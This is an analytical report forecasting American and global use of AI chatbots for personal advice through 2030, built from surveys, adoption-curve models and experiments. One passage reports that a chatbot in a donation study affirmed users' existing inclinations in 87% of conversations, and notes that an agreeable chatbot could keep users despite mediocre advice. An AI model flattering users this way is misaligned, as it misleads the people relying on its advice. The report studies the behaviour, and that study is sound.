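The predicted date of the collapse depended on about a year of falling searches, and searches had become a poor measure of use. People once reached Facebook by googling its name, as Planet Princeton's *Facebook Pokes Fun at Princeton, Debunks Study* explains, but by 2014 most were opening the app on their phones. Cannarella and Spechler had also multiplied the figures after early October 2012 by 0.804 to remove a sudden jump they attributed to a change at Google. They may have been right about the jump,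 but the correction made searches in 2013 look lower relative to 2012.

Facebook had almost 1.2 billion users when the paper appeared. Facebook (2018) reported 2.13 billion monthly users for December 2017, 14% more than a year earlier.

Facebook's data scientists Mike Develin, Lada Adamic and Sean Taylor replied within days with a parody, which Language Log's *The pending demise of Facebook (and Princeton)* reproduces. They used Google data in the same way to forecast that Princeton would have no students by 2021 and that the world would run out of air by 2060. The parody was a fair criticism of search data, but it didn't address the assumption that leaving is contagious. Will Oremus of Slate came closer to that problem when he objected that the paper's finding, that Facebook was like MySpace, was also its starting assumption.

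With a small change, the model no longer always ends in collapse. Cooney, Prieto-Castrillo and Bar-Yam (2016), in *Analysis of Infectious-Recovery Epidemic Models for Membership Dynamics of Online Social Networks*, let former users become potential users again at a rate α. If α is smaller than ν, the share of active users settles at α/ν. With ν at 0.03, that share falls to zero if α is 0 and settles at half if α is 0.015. In their simulations, the curves for different values of α were almost identical during early growth and separated only near the peak. Early growth in the use of AI for advice is likewise poor evidence of how many people will still be asking AI for advice in ten years.

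The assumption that people quit because others quit also fits chatbots less well than social networks, because a chatbot's usefulness doesn't depend on a person's friends using it. A more plausible danger is that many people quit at once after a widely reported scandal, which neither version of the model includes.

### A model of boom and bust

Roman and Bertolotti built a model of linked technologies in which growth can level off and then resume, and another version in which demand booms and collapses. They conclude that a new "AI winter", a long slump in interest and funding, is plausible but not inevitable.

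The version with booms gives every technology a supply, a demand and a level of investment. Sales depend on supply multiplied by demand. Sales use up demand, which then recovers, and they attract investment, which later increases supply. If investment responds strongly enough to sales, supply overshoots, demand falls, then investment falls, and the cycle repeats. Ecologists use similar equations for predators and their prey.

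The cycles were regular with a single technology, but became erratic when Roman and Bertolotti linked several technologies so that demand for one could enlarge the market for its neighbours. A fivefold increase in the strength of this link, which they call the diffusion rate, turned a steady market into a series of booms and busts, and demand eventually fell to zero.

Much of this depends on the assumption that sales use up demand. That is reasonable for a games console, since someone who has just bought one doesn't need another, but much less so for advice. A person who gets a useful answer about a rash may be more likely to come back with the next problem. In the model, investors respond to current sales without looking ahead, and a market's capacity can grow but never shrink. The parameter values are only illustrative, and Roman and Bertolotti say that the model can't predict timing. Their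 comparison with sales of NFTs, a kind of digital collectible, is based on the curves looking similar.

The model also doesn't represent individual users. "Diffusion" here means that growth in one technology stimulates another, so whether users talk about their habit or hide it has no effect in the model. An investment bust could still affect the use of AI for advice if AI companies ran short of money and restricted their free versions. But adoption can continue through a bust, as internet adoption did in the United States while the dot-com bubble was bursting between 2000 and 2002.

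## How does using an assistant turn into relying on its advice?

People who use chatbots more often are more likely to ask them for personal advice, but there is little evidence that frequent use is the cause. Most people who receive advice from a chatbot later say they followed it, but in an experiment with real money, talking to a chatbot made no detectable difference to what people decided. A forecast therefore needs separate estimates of how many people use an assistant, how many of them ask it for advice, and how many stop asking.

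### Penetration, conversion and leaving

The simplest model has two stages, using an assistant and then asking it for advice:

advice users = population × penetration × conversion rate

Out of 1,000 American adults, about 490 use a chatbot. If 55% of those users have asked one for personal advice, that is about 270 people, which matches the single estimate of 27% of adults.

People who start using chatbots later may be less inclined to ask them for advice, so multiplying rising penetration by a fixed conversion rate may overestimate the number of advice users. Suppose 490 adults use a chatbot and 55% of them ask it for advice. If another 110 adults start using one and only 30% of them ask for advice, the number of advice users rises to about 303, but the conversion rate falls to about 50%, even though the earlier users haven't changed their behavior. Keeping the rate at 55% would have produced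 a forecast of 330.

This equation counts everyone who has ever asked for advice. The number of people who still ask also depends on the leaving rate, which is the share of advice users who stop in a given period. For example, a service might gain 100 new advice users every month and lose 10% of its existing ones, none of whom return.

| End of month | People who have ever asked | People still asking |
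|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,200 | 718 |
| 24 | 2,400 | 920 |
| 36 | 3,600 | 977 |
| 48 | 4,800 | 994 |

In the fourth year, the service gains 1,200 new advice users but ends with only about 16 more active users than it had at the start. The active base can't grow past 1,000, because at that size the 10% who leave each month amount to 100 people, as many as join. In general, the limit is new users per month divided by the monthly leaving rate. Halving the leaving rate or doubling the number of new users would raise the limit to 2,000.

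People can also stop asking for advice but keep the assistant for other things. Suppose that each month a share *c* of the assistant users who don't currently ask for advice begin to, a share *e* of those who do ask stop but keep the assistant, and a share *d* of all users quit the assistant altogether. If new users replace the quitters and don't ask for advice at first, the share of assistant users who currently ask settles at

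*c* / (*c* + *d* + *e*)

With *c* at 5%, *d* at 2% and *e* at 3%, the result is 50%. Lowering *e* to 1% raises it to 62.5%, slightly more than raising *c* to 8% would. Keeping people can therefore matter as much as persuading them to start. It may also depend on different factors, as the study of Microsoft's engineers suggested when it compared trying a tool with continuing to use it. Nobody seems to have published estimates of *c* or *e* for personal advice.

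### Do frequent users ask for more advice?

In the Elon University survey, 30% of people who used chatbots a few times a year had used AI for at least one of the seven social, emotional or personal purposes. The share was 35% for people who used chatbots a few times a month, 49% for a few times a week, and 66% for daily users. The published table shows 0% for people who used chatbots once a year or less only because the survey's designers screened them out.

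These figures also count people who used an assistant to amuse themselves, so they aren't conversion rates for advice. But Rainie and Husser also report the share of people in each usage group who had sought advice on personal matters in the past six months. Multiplying the two shares gives a rough rate of advice-seeking among all users at each level.

| Chatbot use | Any social, emotional or personal purpose | Of those, sought personal advice | Sought personal advice, as a share of all users at this level |
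|---|---|---|---|
| A few times a year | 30% | 13% | 4% |
| A few times a month or week | About 43% | 34% | 15% |
| Daily | 66% | 51% | 34% |

The gap is much wider for advice than for the broader category, and it varies by topic. Among people with at least one qualifying purpose, 44% of the least frequent users had ever explored health or lifestyle with AI, compared with 80% of daily users. For family matters, the figures were 6% and 45%. Many people may start with health and turn to family problems later, if at all, but a single survey can't show the order.

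Frequent use may not be why people ask for advice. Someone who wants advice about her divorce may become a daily user by talking to ChatGPT about it every night. Age could also affect both habits. In the Elon group, 41% of people under 45 used chatbots daily, compared with 26% of older people, and 43% had sought personal advice, compared with 30% of older people. Daily users also had more experience, with 24% having used AI for three years or more, compared with 7% of the least frequent users.

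Daily users also have more conversations in which they could ask for advice, so some gap would appear even if all users were equally likely to ask in any one conversation.

An employer could test whether using a chatbot more leads people to ask it for advice by giving randomly chosen staff subscriptions for their work, then asking all staff six months later whether they use chatbots for personal advice. Until someone does this, it would be unwise to assume that people who move from monthly to daily use will start asking for advice as often as today's daily users do.

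### What changes with experience

Data from OpenAI and Anthropic seem to conflict on how use changes as people gain experience. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that, six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude for at least six months had fewer personal conversations.

OpenAI's count of the kinds of task a user has tried is cumulative, so it can't fall. Someone who tries five kinds in her first month and one new kind in each of the next five months has a count of ten, even if she now uses ChatGPT only for recipes. The measure is reasonable evidence that more people will have asked for advice at least once, but it can't show whether they still ask for it.

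The 50% rise in messages is more informative because message counts can fall as well as rise. OpenAI compared each user's latest 28 days with their first 28, using a 0.1% sample of accounts created between mid-October 2025 and 1 May 2026. The data end on 31 May, so only people who joined in the first six or seven weeks could contribute to the six-month figure. The result also depends on how OpenAI counted people who quit. If 100 people each start at ten messages a day, then 40 quit and the other 60 increase to 15, average use among those who remain rises by 50% but total use falls by 10%.

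Anthropic's finding comes from the March 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations from 5 to 12 February and compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-term users had 10% fewer personal conversations and were 7 percentage points more likely to use Claude for work. Personal conversations made up 38% of the total for people who had joined a year earlier and 44% for the newest users.

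The simplest explanation is that different kinds of people joined at different times. Early users of Claude were often programmers, and Anthropic says that rising sign-ups from about February brought in more casual users. Personal use rose from 35% of conversations in November to 42% in February, partly because many students were on holiday and did less coursework. The personal share was therefore rising across the service but was lower among long-time users, as one would expect if newcomers used Claude differently.

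People who left are also missing from the comparison. Suppose 44 of every 100 new users come mainly for personal reasons and 56 mainly for work. If 37% of the personal users and 20% of the work users leave within a year, the personal share falls from 44% to 38% even if no one changes their habits. Anthropic acknowledges both problems. It did adjust for the type of task, the user's country and other factors, but in a separate analysis of whether conversations succeeded.

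Experienced users can have more personal conversations than new users even if these make up a smaller share of their use. If a new user has ten conversations a month and an experienced user has 15, personal shares of 44% and 38% give 4.4 and 5.7 personal conversations. Many personal conversations also aren't requests for advice. The tasks most typical of newer users included writing haikus, checking sports scores and choosing food for a party, so people could have fewer conversations like these while asking more often about their health.

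The sociologist Mark Carrigan had argued that people who ask a chatbot to do things tend to start talking to it about personal matters, because they get used to telling it about their lives. The supervisor in Leeds, who asked for help with a cover letter and later with a job offer, is an example. In *Regular Claude users are slightly less likely to have personal conversations*, Carrigan calls Anthropic's result a challenge to his argument but still thinks the mechanism is real. This is fair, because the result can't show how any individual's use changed. Anthropic could answer much of the question by following everyone who joined in a given month, including those who leave, and reporting how many asked for guidance in each later month.

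### Do people follow the advice?

The UK AI Security Institute's trial is the most direct study of whether people act on what a chatbot tells them. Luettgau and colleagues recruited 2,302 people in the UK and had each choose health, careers or relationships as a topic. They randomly assigned people to discuss that topic for 20 minutes with one of eight versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, or to chat with the model about hobbies. The eight versions covered every combination of three settings: a more safety-minded prompt, an instruction to give practical suggestions, and access to the participant's personal details. About 95% of people returned for a follow-up two to three weeks later.

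Among people who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% reported following the advice, 16 points more than in the hobby group. That difference doesn't measure the effect of AI advice on behaviour, because every group talked to a chatbot. Among people who had discussed a personal topic, the share who reported following the advice was 73.0% for health, 70.5% for relationships and 64.8% for careers. Career advice may take longer than three weeks to act on.

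People weren't much more cautious when more was at stake. Among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% reported following the advice, and the rate was also above 60% for suggestions that were hard to reverse or had large consequences. More experienced chatbot users were somewhat more likely to follow the advice. Reliance may grow with use, or these users may have been more receptive to the advice from the start.

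Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, but this difference in well-being had disappeared by the follow-up. Roughly 6 to 8% of people in each condition had developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety. People who followed the advice reported better well-being than those who didn't, but this was equally true in the hobby group, so the difference may reflect the kind of person who follows advice. The researchers filtered out the few potentially harmful replies.

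All of this evidence is self-reported. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) observed a decision directly in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. They gave participants a chance to win £97 and asked how much of it they would donate to the Against Malaria Foundation. Before deciding, some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5 (a newer OpenAI model), some with another participant, and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisors.

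Participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors. But average donations did not differ statistically significantly between the groups. They were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. With about 140 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect. Deciding how much to donate is also different from the problems people bring to a chatbot because they don't know what to do.

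The AI's agreeableness may help explain the result. It affirmed what the person was already inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. When researchers asked the same model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, the sums it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.90. If advice has shifted towards what people already planned, they can truthfully say they followed it even though it changed little. Forecasting how many people will rely on AI therefore doesn't tell us how many decisions it will change.

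### Repetition and memory

In an early study of repeated use, Akbulut and colleagues had participants talk to a Google model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Their reported willingness to take its advice rose slightly with each session, and they found it increasingly competent and useful. By the end, after adjusting for their initial comfort, they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts.

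These results are consistent with the idea that habit builds reliance, but the researchers paid people to come back every day. Outside a study, people who disliked the advice could have stopped after the first session. The study also had no group that spent the week without AI, so some of the change may come from participants answering the same questions repeatedly or guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

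The study compared an ordinary chatbot with one that received summaries of earlier conversations and another that had answers from a long questionnaire. People's willingness to take advice didn't grow significantly faster with the chatbot that received summaries than with the ordinary one. After the first session, before it had any summaries to use, people were less willing to take its advice than the ordinary chatbot's, so the instructions to personalise its replies may have put them off. They did reveal more about themselves to it as the week went on.

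In the UK trial, giving the chatbot personal details raised reported advice-following from 73.6% to 77.7%. The two studies together suggest that memory features have a small effect over days or weeks. Someone who has spent two years explaining her family to an assistant may be more reluctant to start again with another one, but neither study was long enough to detect that.

### Cost, trust and privacy

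Some people ask a chatbot because a professional is too expensive or hard to reach. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, users told Claude this, though Anthropic didn't say how many. In 22% of the guidance conversations, people mentioned that they had also turned to family, friends, professionals or other sources, so they were using Claude at least partly as a second opinion.

In the Elon group, 44% of people with incomes of $100,000 or more had sought personal advice, compared with 33% of those with incomes under $50,000. If cost were the main reason for asking, the poorer group should have asked more. The difference could be explained by how often each group used chatbots, since 44% of the richer group used them daily, compared with 28% of the poorer group. High fees may still lead people without alternatives to depend more on the answers once they ask, but the survey doesn't measure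 that.

Trust rises steeply with use. In the same group, 66% of daily users trusted AI's information and advice completely or quite a lot, compared with 11% of those who used chatbots a few times a year. Trust probably leads people to use AI more, and good experiences probably build trust.

Distrust about privacy is common but doesn't stop everyone from using AI for personal purposes. In the Elon group, all of whom used AI for social or personal purposes, 22% had no trust at all that their conversations were private. The figure was 45% among the least frequent users and 13% among daily users. The group excluded anyone who avoids all personal use, so the survey can't show how many people do so because of privacy concerns.

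Pew Research Center (2026) asked people who don't use chatbots why they don't. In the February survey, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, followed by concerns about data privacy and accuracy. Not knowing how to use a chatbot was a major reason for 29%, and only 14% said fear of other people's judgement was a reason at all. These answers concern chatbots in general, and people who don't mind being seen using one to draft a letter might mind being seen asking it about debt. But the answers suggest that better privacy protection alone would bring in relatively few non-users, since most of them aren't interested in using a chatbot.

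### Bad first impressions

A poor answer can leave someone with too low an opinion of a chatbot for years, because people who stop using it also stop learning how good it is. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Adopt Generative AI*, call this a belief trap. Suppose a woman will consult a chatbot only if she expects the answer to be worth at least 5 out of 10. She starts out expecting a 6, but its first answer, about her pension, is worth a 2. If she gives her old opinion and the new experience equal weight, she now expects a 4 and doesn't return, even if most answers would have been worth a 7. A man who starts out expecting a 9 keeps asking and gradually learns that most answers are worth a 7, as people who overestimate the chatbot tend to do.

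Ma and colleagues fitted a statistical model of this process to the web browsing of several thousand people in the six months after ChatGPT's launch. They estimated that people without a college education and people with weaker English gained more from each use but were slower to revise their opinion of it. In simulations, slow learners were more likely to fall into the trap, and training programmes that gave people more experience with the tool reduced the risk. The data show only when people visited ChatGPT, so the researchers had to infer people's beliefs from whether they came back. The data also cover use for any purpose, not just advice, at a time when the answers were much worse than they are now. People who gave up then may still be judging chatbots by the 2023 version.

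Personal advice is especially hard to judge, because people rarely find out what would have happened otherwise. The supervisor in Leeds will never know how she would have fared if she had stayed in her old job. People may therefore mistake a pleasant answer for a good one. In the donation experiment, people who felt that their advisor agreed with them also tended to see the advisor as less manipulative, whether it was a person or an AI. An agreeable chatbot could thus keep its users even if its advice were mediocre.

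*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. This is weak evidence that the advice is good, because people who found it unhelpful may have stopped, and some of them would no longer describe themselves as users. Anthropic's long-standing users are an unreliable guide to newcomers for the same reason. A survey of people who used to ask chatbots about their health would help show how many have stopped and whether a bad answer was why.

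## How many people might use AI advisors by 2030?

By early 2030, 30% to 43% of American adults will probably have asked a chatbot for advice on a personal decision or problem, compared with about 27% in mid-2026. This forecast assumes that 60% to 85% of adults will use a chatbot by then and that half of those users will have asked for such advice. If only advice about relationships, friendships and life choices is counted, the same method gives 13% to 18%.

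### What the expert panel expects

The closest published forecast is about AI companionship. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy specialists about the future of AI. It also surveys 60 superforecasters (people with excellent records in past tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public.

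*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which covers 339 experts, reports forecasts of the share of US adults who "will self-report using AI for companionship at least once daily".

| Date | Median expert | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 (poll result) | 6% | |
| End of 2027 | 10% | 8 to 15% |
| End of 2030 | 15% | 11 to 25% |
| End of 2040 | 30% | 16 to 40% |

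Superforecasters gave similar answers, while the median member of the public expected only 20% by 2040. The typical expert was also unsure of their own forecast, seeing a one in four chance that the 2030 figure would be 10% or less and a one in four chance that it would be 25% or more.

The 6% comes from an AP-NORC poll, which also found that 16% of adults had ever used AI for companionship. The poll let respondents decide what companionship meant. The rules for settling the forecast are broader and accept national polls about daily use for "companionship, emotional support, social interaction, or simulated relationships". A man who asks ChatGPT every evening how to handle his boss might say yes to emotional support and no to companionship, so the result could depend on which poll is used.

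Results from 2026 polls depend heavily on how the question is worded. Pew found that 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice, at any frequency. In Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), 35% of adults said they had tried a companion app and 8% called themselves frequent users.

None of this is a forecast of how many people will use AI for advice. Someone who asks a chatbot about her mortgage twice a year uses AI for advice, but she falls far below the panel's daily threshold.

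The panel doesn't seem to have updated these numbers. Later surveys covered other subjects, such as AI research, robotics and security. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the survey of April and May 2026 was the first to repeat an earlier question, about AI's overall impact on society by 2040. Experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates. They might raise the companionship forecast too, but they could expect AI to matter more without expecting more people to confide in it.

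The panel's forecasts are worth checking against the original paper. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeats the companionship medians correctly, but it says experts expect generative AI to assist 80% of US work hours by 2030, when the panel's figure is 18%.

### Did the experts mean to set a ceiling?

It is tempting to draw a logistic curve through the experts' medians and read off where companionship will level off. On a logistic curve with ceiling *K*, the quantity ln[*F*/(*K* − *F*)] rises by the same amount every year, where *F* is the share of adults. The medians rise from 6% to 15% in 5.5 years and from 15% to 30% in the next ten, so *K* has to satisfy

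[ln(15/(*K* − 15)) − ln(6/(*K* − 6))] / 5.5 = [ln(30/(*K* − 30)) − ln(15/(*K* − 15))] / 10

The solution is about 33.4%, with both sides equal to 0.24 a year. Counting in whole calendar years (2025, 2030 and 2040) gives 32.4%. The curve gives 9.5% for the end of 2027, close to the experts' median of 10%, the only median left out of the calculation.

The experts almost certainly didn't mean this. Nobody asked them for a ceiling. A quarter of them expected more than 40% of adults to use AI for companionship every day by 2040, and a tenth expected more than 60%. The median at each date may also come from a different expert, so the curve may not match any one expert's view.

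The ceiling is a product of the logistic equation. The medians lie close to a straight line, rising by 1.6 percentage points a year until 2030 and 1.5 points a year after that. A logistic curve is nearly straight only around its midpoint, so the fitted curve must have its midpoint in the early 2030s and flatten out soon after 2040. If the median for 2040 had been 35% instead of 30%, the ceiling would have been 42%, and if it had been 40%, the ceiling would have been 53%. The logistic fit to ChatGPT's user counts failed for much the same reason.

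Some forecasters suggested a limit. One wrote that about a quarter of American adults go to therapy and that AI companionship might level off at that share. Another thought the best comparison was Facebook, which about half of adults used daily in 2021. Both arguments rely on how many people want such a product, which is a better basis for a ceiling than the shape of a curve.

### How good are forecasts of AI use?

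The market research firm EMARKETER has forecast American use of generative AI since July 2023, so its record is one of the longest available. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT Usage to Grow Nearly 900% in 2023* (2023) predicted that more than 100 million people would use generative AI at least once a month in 2024. EMARKETER's *The huge surge of new generative AI users will slow* predicted that 34.0% of the population, or about 116 million people, would do so in 2025.

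The forecast was very accurate, judging by the firm's own later estimates. EMARKETER's *Generative AI hits 100 million user milestone in US* (2024) put the number of US users at 100.1 million in 2024, and the firm expected more than 120 million by the end of 2025, according to MediaPost's *Stock Platform Predicts GAI Growth, Use*. But because the firm produced both the forecast and the estimates, this isn't an independent check.

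The forecast's accuracy depends on which outside survey is used. S&P Global's *Adoption of generative AI tools is skyrocketing in the US* (2025) found that 46% of online adults used generative AI. That is roughly 34% of the whole population even if no children used it, so the forecast was about right or slightly low. Verasight's *2025 August AI Survey* (2025) found that 59% of adults had asked a chatbot something in the past month. That is about 46% of the population, which would make the forecast a quarter too low.

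EMARKETER's next long-range forecast was less accurate. *GenAI User Forecast 2025* (Bourne, 2025) projected that about 51% of American internet users would use generative AI by 2029. A year later, *US GenAI Consumer Adoption Forecast H1 2026* (Elliott and Liu, 2026) reported that about half of people online already used AI.

Part of that jump may come from a change in what EMARKETER counts. Its April 2026 forecast excludes AI embedded in search engines (EMARKETER, 2026). The June definition in *Generative AI Users* (2026) still excludes AI search summaries but includes conversational search such as Google's AI Mode.

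OpenAI made the opposite mistake and overestimated ChatGPT's growth. It wanted ChatGPT to have a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). Linear interpolation between the counts announced for October and February gives about 860 million at the end of December, 14% below the goal. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) describes the delay as the first real sign that the company was having trouble meeting its own forecasts.

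Companies set goals partly to motivate staff, so missing a goal is weaker evidence than missing a forecast. People were also spreading across more products. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) judged overall adoption to be roughly on trend in late 2025, when OpenAI was falling behind its goal.

Forecasts of what AI can do have more often been too low than too high. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes earlier research in which both groups underestimated AI's progress on three standard tests. The expert panel also forecast too low in late 2025, when its median expert expected the best AI model to solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one version of the test soon after the survey closed. Forecasts over shorter periods have been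 more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was almost exactly right on two tests, fairly close on two others, and 20 points too low on a fifth.

Forecasts of AI use have erred in both directions, so it makes sense to widen the ranges for companionship and advice rather than raise them. The same forecasters underestimated AI's progress in programming, but that alone is not a reason to expect more use. A model's score can double in a month without changing whom people ask for advice about a divorce.

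### How many adults will use an assistant?

A forecast for American adults can start from two Pew surveys, which found that 33% used chatbots in August 2024 and 49% in February 2026. Fitting a logistic curve to only two points requires assuming a ceiling, the maximum share of adults who will ever use chatbots, so the calculation below uses ceilings of 60%, 80% and 100%.

With a ceiling of 80%, it goes like this:

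1. In August 2024, ln[*F*/(*K* − *F*)] was ln(33/47), or −0.354.
2. In February 2026 it was ln(49/31), or 0.458.
3. It therefore rose by 0.811 in a year and a half, or 0.541 a year.
4. Four more years at that rate bring it to 0.458 + 4 × 0.541 = 2.622 in February 2030.
5. Converting back, *F* = 80 / (1 + e^(−2.622)), which is 74.6%.

| Ceiling | August 2024 | February 2026 | Rise per year | February 2030 | Adults using a chatbot in February 2030 |
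|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.201 | 1.494 | 0.862 | 4.942 | 60% |
| 80% | −0.354 | 0.458 | 0.541 | 2.622 | 75% |
| 100% | −0.708 | −0.040 | 0.445 | 1.742 | 85% |

The 60% ceiling looks too low. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, 61.8% of people aged 18 to 64 were already using generative AI in May 2026, and the share was growing by about 10 points a year. Older adults use it less, but a 60% ceiling for all adults would require growth to stop almost immediately. A 100% ceiling is also hard to believe, since smartphone adoption has stayed at 91% for three surveys and most people who don't use chatbots say they aren't interested. The 80% ceiling is the most reasonable of the three, although 70% or 90% would be just as defensible.

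Other methods give similar estimates. Comparison with the earlier technologies that passed 50% gives a range of 62 to 76% by early 2030. Elliott and Liu forecast almost 190 million American users of AI tools by 2030. That would be about 68% of the adult population if all of them were adults, but some will be teenagers, so the share of adults would be lower.

### From assistant users to advice users

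The forecaster then multiplies assistant use by the conversion rate, which is the share of assistant users who seek personal advice. The lowest plausible rate comes from the Elon survey, in which 27% of online adults were in the companion group and 38% of that group had sought advice on personal matters in the past six months. That is 10.3% of online adults, and dividing it by Pew's 49% for assistant use gives a conversion rate of 0.21.

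A rate of 0.5 fits the broader definition of an AI life advisor, which includes health, work and money. It is a little below the 0.55 implied by today's best estimate of 27% of adults, because people who start using chatbots late may be less inclined to ask them for advice.

| Adults using a chatbot in early 2030 | Advice use at a conversion rate of 0.21 | Advice use at a conversion rate of 0.5 |
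|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13% | 30% |
| 75% | 16% | 37% |
| 85% | 18% | 43% |

The column with the lower figures shows the share of adults who will have sought advice about relationships, friendships or life choices in the previous six months. The column with the higher figures shows the share who will ever have asked for advice on any personal decision or problem. A forecaster who needs a single number for the broader measure could use 37%.

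The conversion rate divides an Elon figure by a Pew figure, and the two are not quite comparable. Elon's percentages are shares of online adults in May, while Pew's are shares of all adults in February. If 95% of adults are online, Pew's 49% becomes about 52% of online adults, which lowers the conversion rate to 0.20. If chatbot use also grew by three or four points between the surveys, the rate falls to about 0.19. Pew also asked whether people "ever use" a chatbot, while Elon asked about particular purposes in the past six months. Sampling error in Elon's 38% could move the rate by about 0.02 in either direction. At 75% assistant use, these corrections change the forecast by only a point or two.

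New users' behavior matters more. Suppose no more of today's users start asking for advice, and only 30% of new users ask. With assistant use at 75%, advice use would be 27% plus 30% of the 26 percentage points of new users, or about 35%. If experience gradually raises the share of today's users who ask for advice to 70%, and 40% of new users ask too, the total is 45%.

### Why conversion matters more than new users

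The forecast varies more across the table's columns (conversion rate) than across its rows (assistant use). Raising the conversion rate from 0.21 to 0.5 adds 22 percentage points when assistant use is 75%, while raising assistant use from 60% to 85% adds 13 points when the conversion rate is 0.5.

This comparison is somewhat unfair because most of the difference between 0.21 and 0.5 comes from different definitions of advice. A fairer test keeps the broad definition and uses its full range of uncertainty, in which 41% to 71% of chatbot users have asked for advice. If we knew that 75% of adults would use a chatbot in 2030, our forecast for advice use would still range from 31% to 53%. If we instead knew that the conversion rate would be 0.55, but not how many people would use chatbots, the forecast would range from 33% to 47%.

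Conversion therefore still matters more than the number of AI users, though by less than the table suggests. Several firms regularly publish estimates of how many Americans use AI, but hardly anyone repeatedly asks the same sample, in the same words, whether they have asked AI what to do.

### What two surveys cannot establish

A logistic curve with any ceiling above 49% can be drawn exactly through both of Pew's points. The data therefore give no reason to choose a ceiling of 80% over 60% or 100%, and they can't show whether adoption follows a logistic curve at all. A straight line through the same points reaches 92% in February 2030.

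The curves also stay close together for a while, giving 55%, 58% and 60% for February 2027. The last two are less than 2 points apart, which is about Pew's margin of error, so one more survey might cast doubt on the lowest ceiling but would do little to distinguish between the other two.

Pew's change of wording adds to the uncertainty, because the 33% for 2024 can include people who had tried a chatbot and given up. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) also notes that the 2024 question went only to people who had heard at least a little about chatbots. If only 28% were still using a chatbot in 2024 (an invented figure), growth since then was faster than it looks. The curve with an 80% ceiling would then reach 77% in early 2030 instead of 75%, and the curve with a 100% ceiling would reach 91% instead of 85%.

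The starting level is uncertain too. Verasight's 59% for September 2025 is 10 points higher than Pew's figure from five months later. The difference probably comes from who answers each firm's surveys and how the firms ask their questions. If Verasight's figure is more accurate, the country has already reached the lowest of the three ceilings.

### A forecast for the whole world

No survey like Pew's covers the world, so a global forecast has to begin with companies' user counts, which depend on how a user is defined. For 2025, the stock research platform Stocklytics expected nearly 350 million people to use AI apps, according to MediaPost. That was fewer than the 400 million weekly users OpenAI announced for ChatGPT alone that February. In March 2025, IDC's *Worldwide Consumer GenAI Users Forecast, 2025–2029* (2025) referred to "billions" of users, because it counted people who deliberately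 used an AI feature inside a search engine or social media app at least once a month. Stocklytics expected 952 million users by 2030, but ChatGPT alone passed that total in 2026.

The two Bass curves that came closest to ChatGPT's September count give 2.5 and 3.1 billion weekly users in early 2030. If a quarter of them still asked about healthcare in a given week, that would be about 625 to 775 million people. This is only a rough estimate of scale, because the curves don't account for people who quit and the quarter includes questions about insurance paperwork.

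The conversion rate could also be quite different elsewhere. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study, the share of ChatGPT conversations about health was twice as high among Brazilian participants as among Pakistani ones. Someone who lives three hours from a clinic has a stronger reason to ask a chatbot about a fever than someone with a family doctor nearby, but may have a weaker internet connection and fewer languages to choose from. A global total would also include teenagers, whom the American forecast leaves out.

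### Regulation, a scandal or a better product

The forecast above counts everyone who has ever asked for advice, so bad news would barely change it. Weekly use is a better measure of the effect of shocks. Roughly one adult in ten now asks a chatbot for personal advice in a given week, or about a fifth of chatbot users. The figures below are illustrations, not estimates.

| What happens by early 2030 | Adults using a chatbot | Share of them asking for advice each week | Adults asking each week |
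|---|---|---|---|
| Present habits continue | 75% | 20% | 15% |
| Rules restrict health and money advice | 75% | 15% | 11% |
| A scandal damages trust | 65% | 12% | 8% |
| Much better advice | 85% | 35% | 30% |

Regulation would probably affect conversion but have little effect on assistant use. If a law made chatbots refuse questions about a person's own medicines or pension, people would still use them for letters and recipes. EMARKETER called regulation a wild card in its 2023 forecast, and experts still disagree about it. Murphy and colleagues asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that various obstacles had significantly slowed AI adoption. The median answers were 30 to 35% for regulation and 40% for unreliability, so the typical expert didn't expect a majority to blame either.

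A scandal could lower both numbers, especially if it happened the month before a survey in 2030. People might have forgotten one from 2027 by then. Some of the panel's more cautious forecasters thought that suicides possibly linked to AI companions could reduce trust and lead to tighter rules. Many forecasters who expected rapid growth thought regulation was unlikely.

Better products would mainly raise conversion, if people can tell that the advice has improved. In the panel's 2026 survey, 37% of the public expected AI to make people better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts, and 39% of the public expected people to get worse. Even so, Elliott and Liu report that people are turning to AI more for health and personalised recommendations. They also expect Google to bring in most of the new users, many of them through search. People may not count that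 as asking a chatbot, so the habit could grow faster than surveys record.

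## Which early signals would show where adoption is heading?

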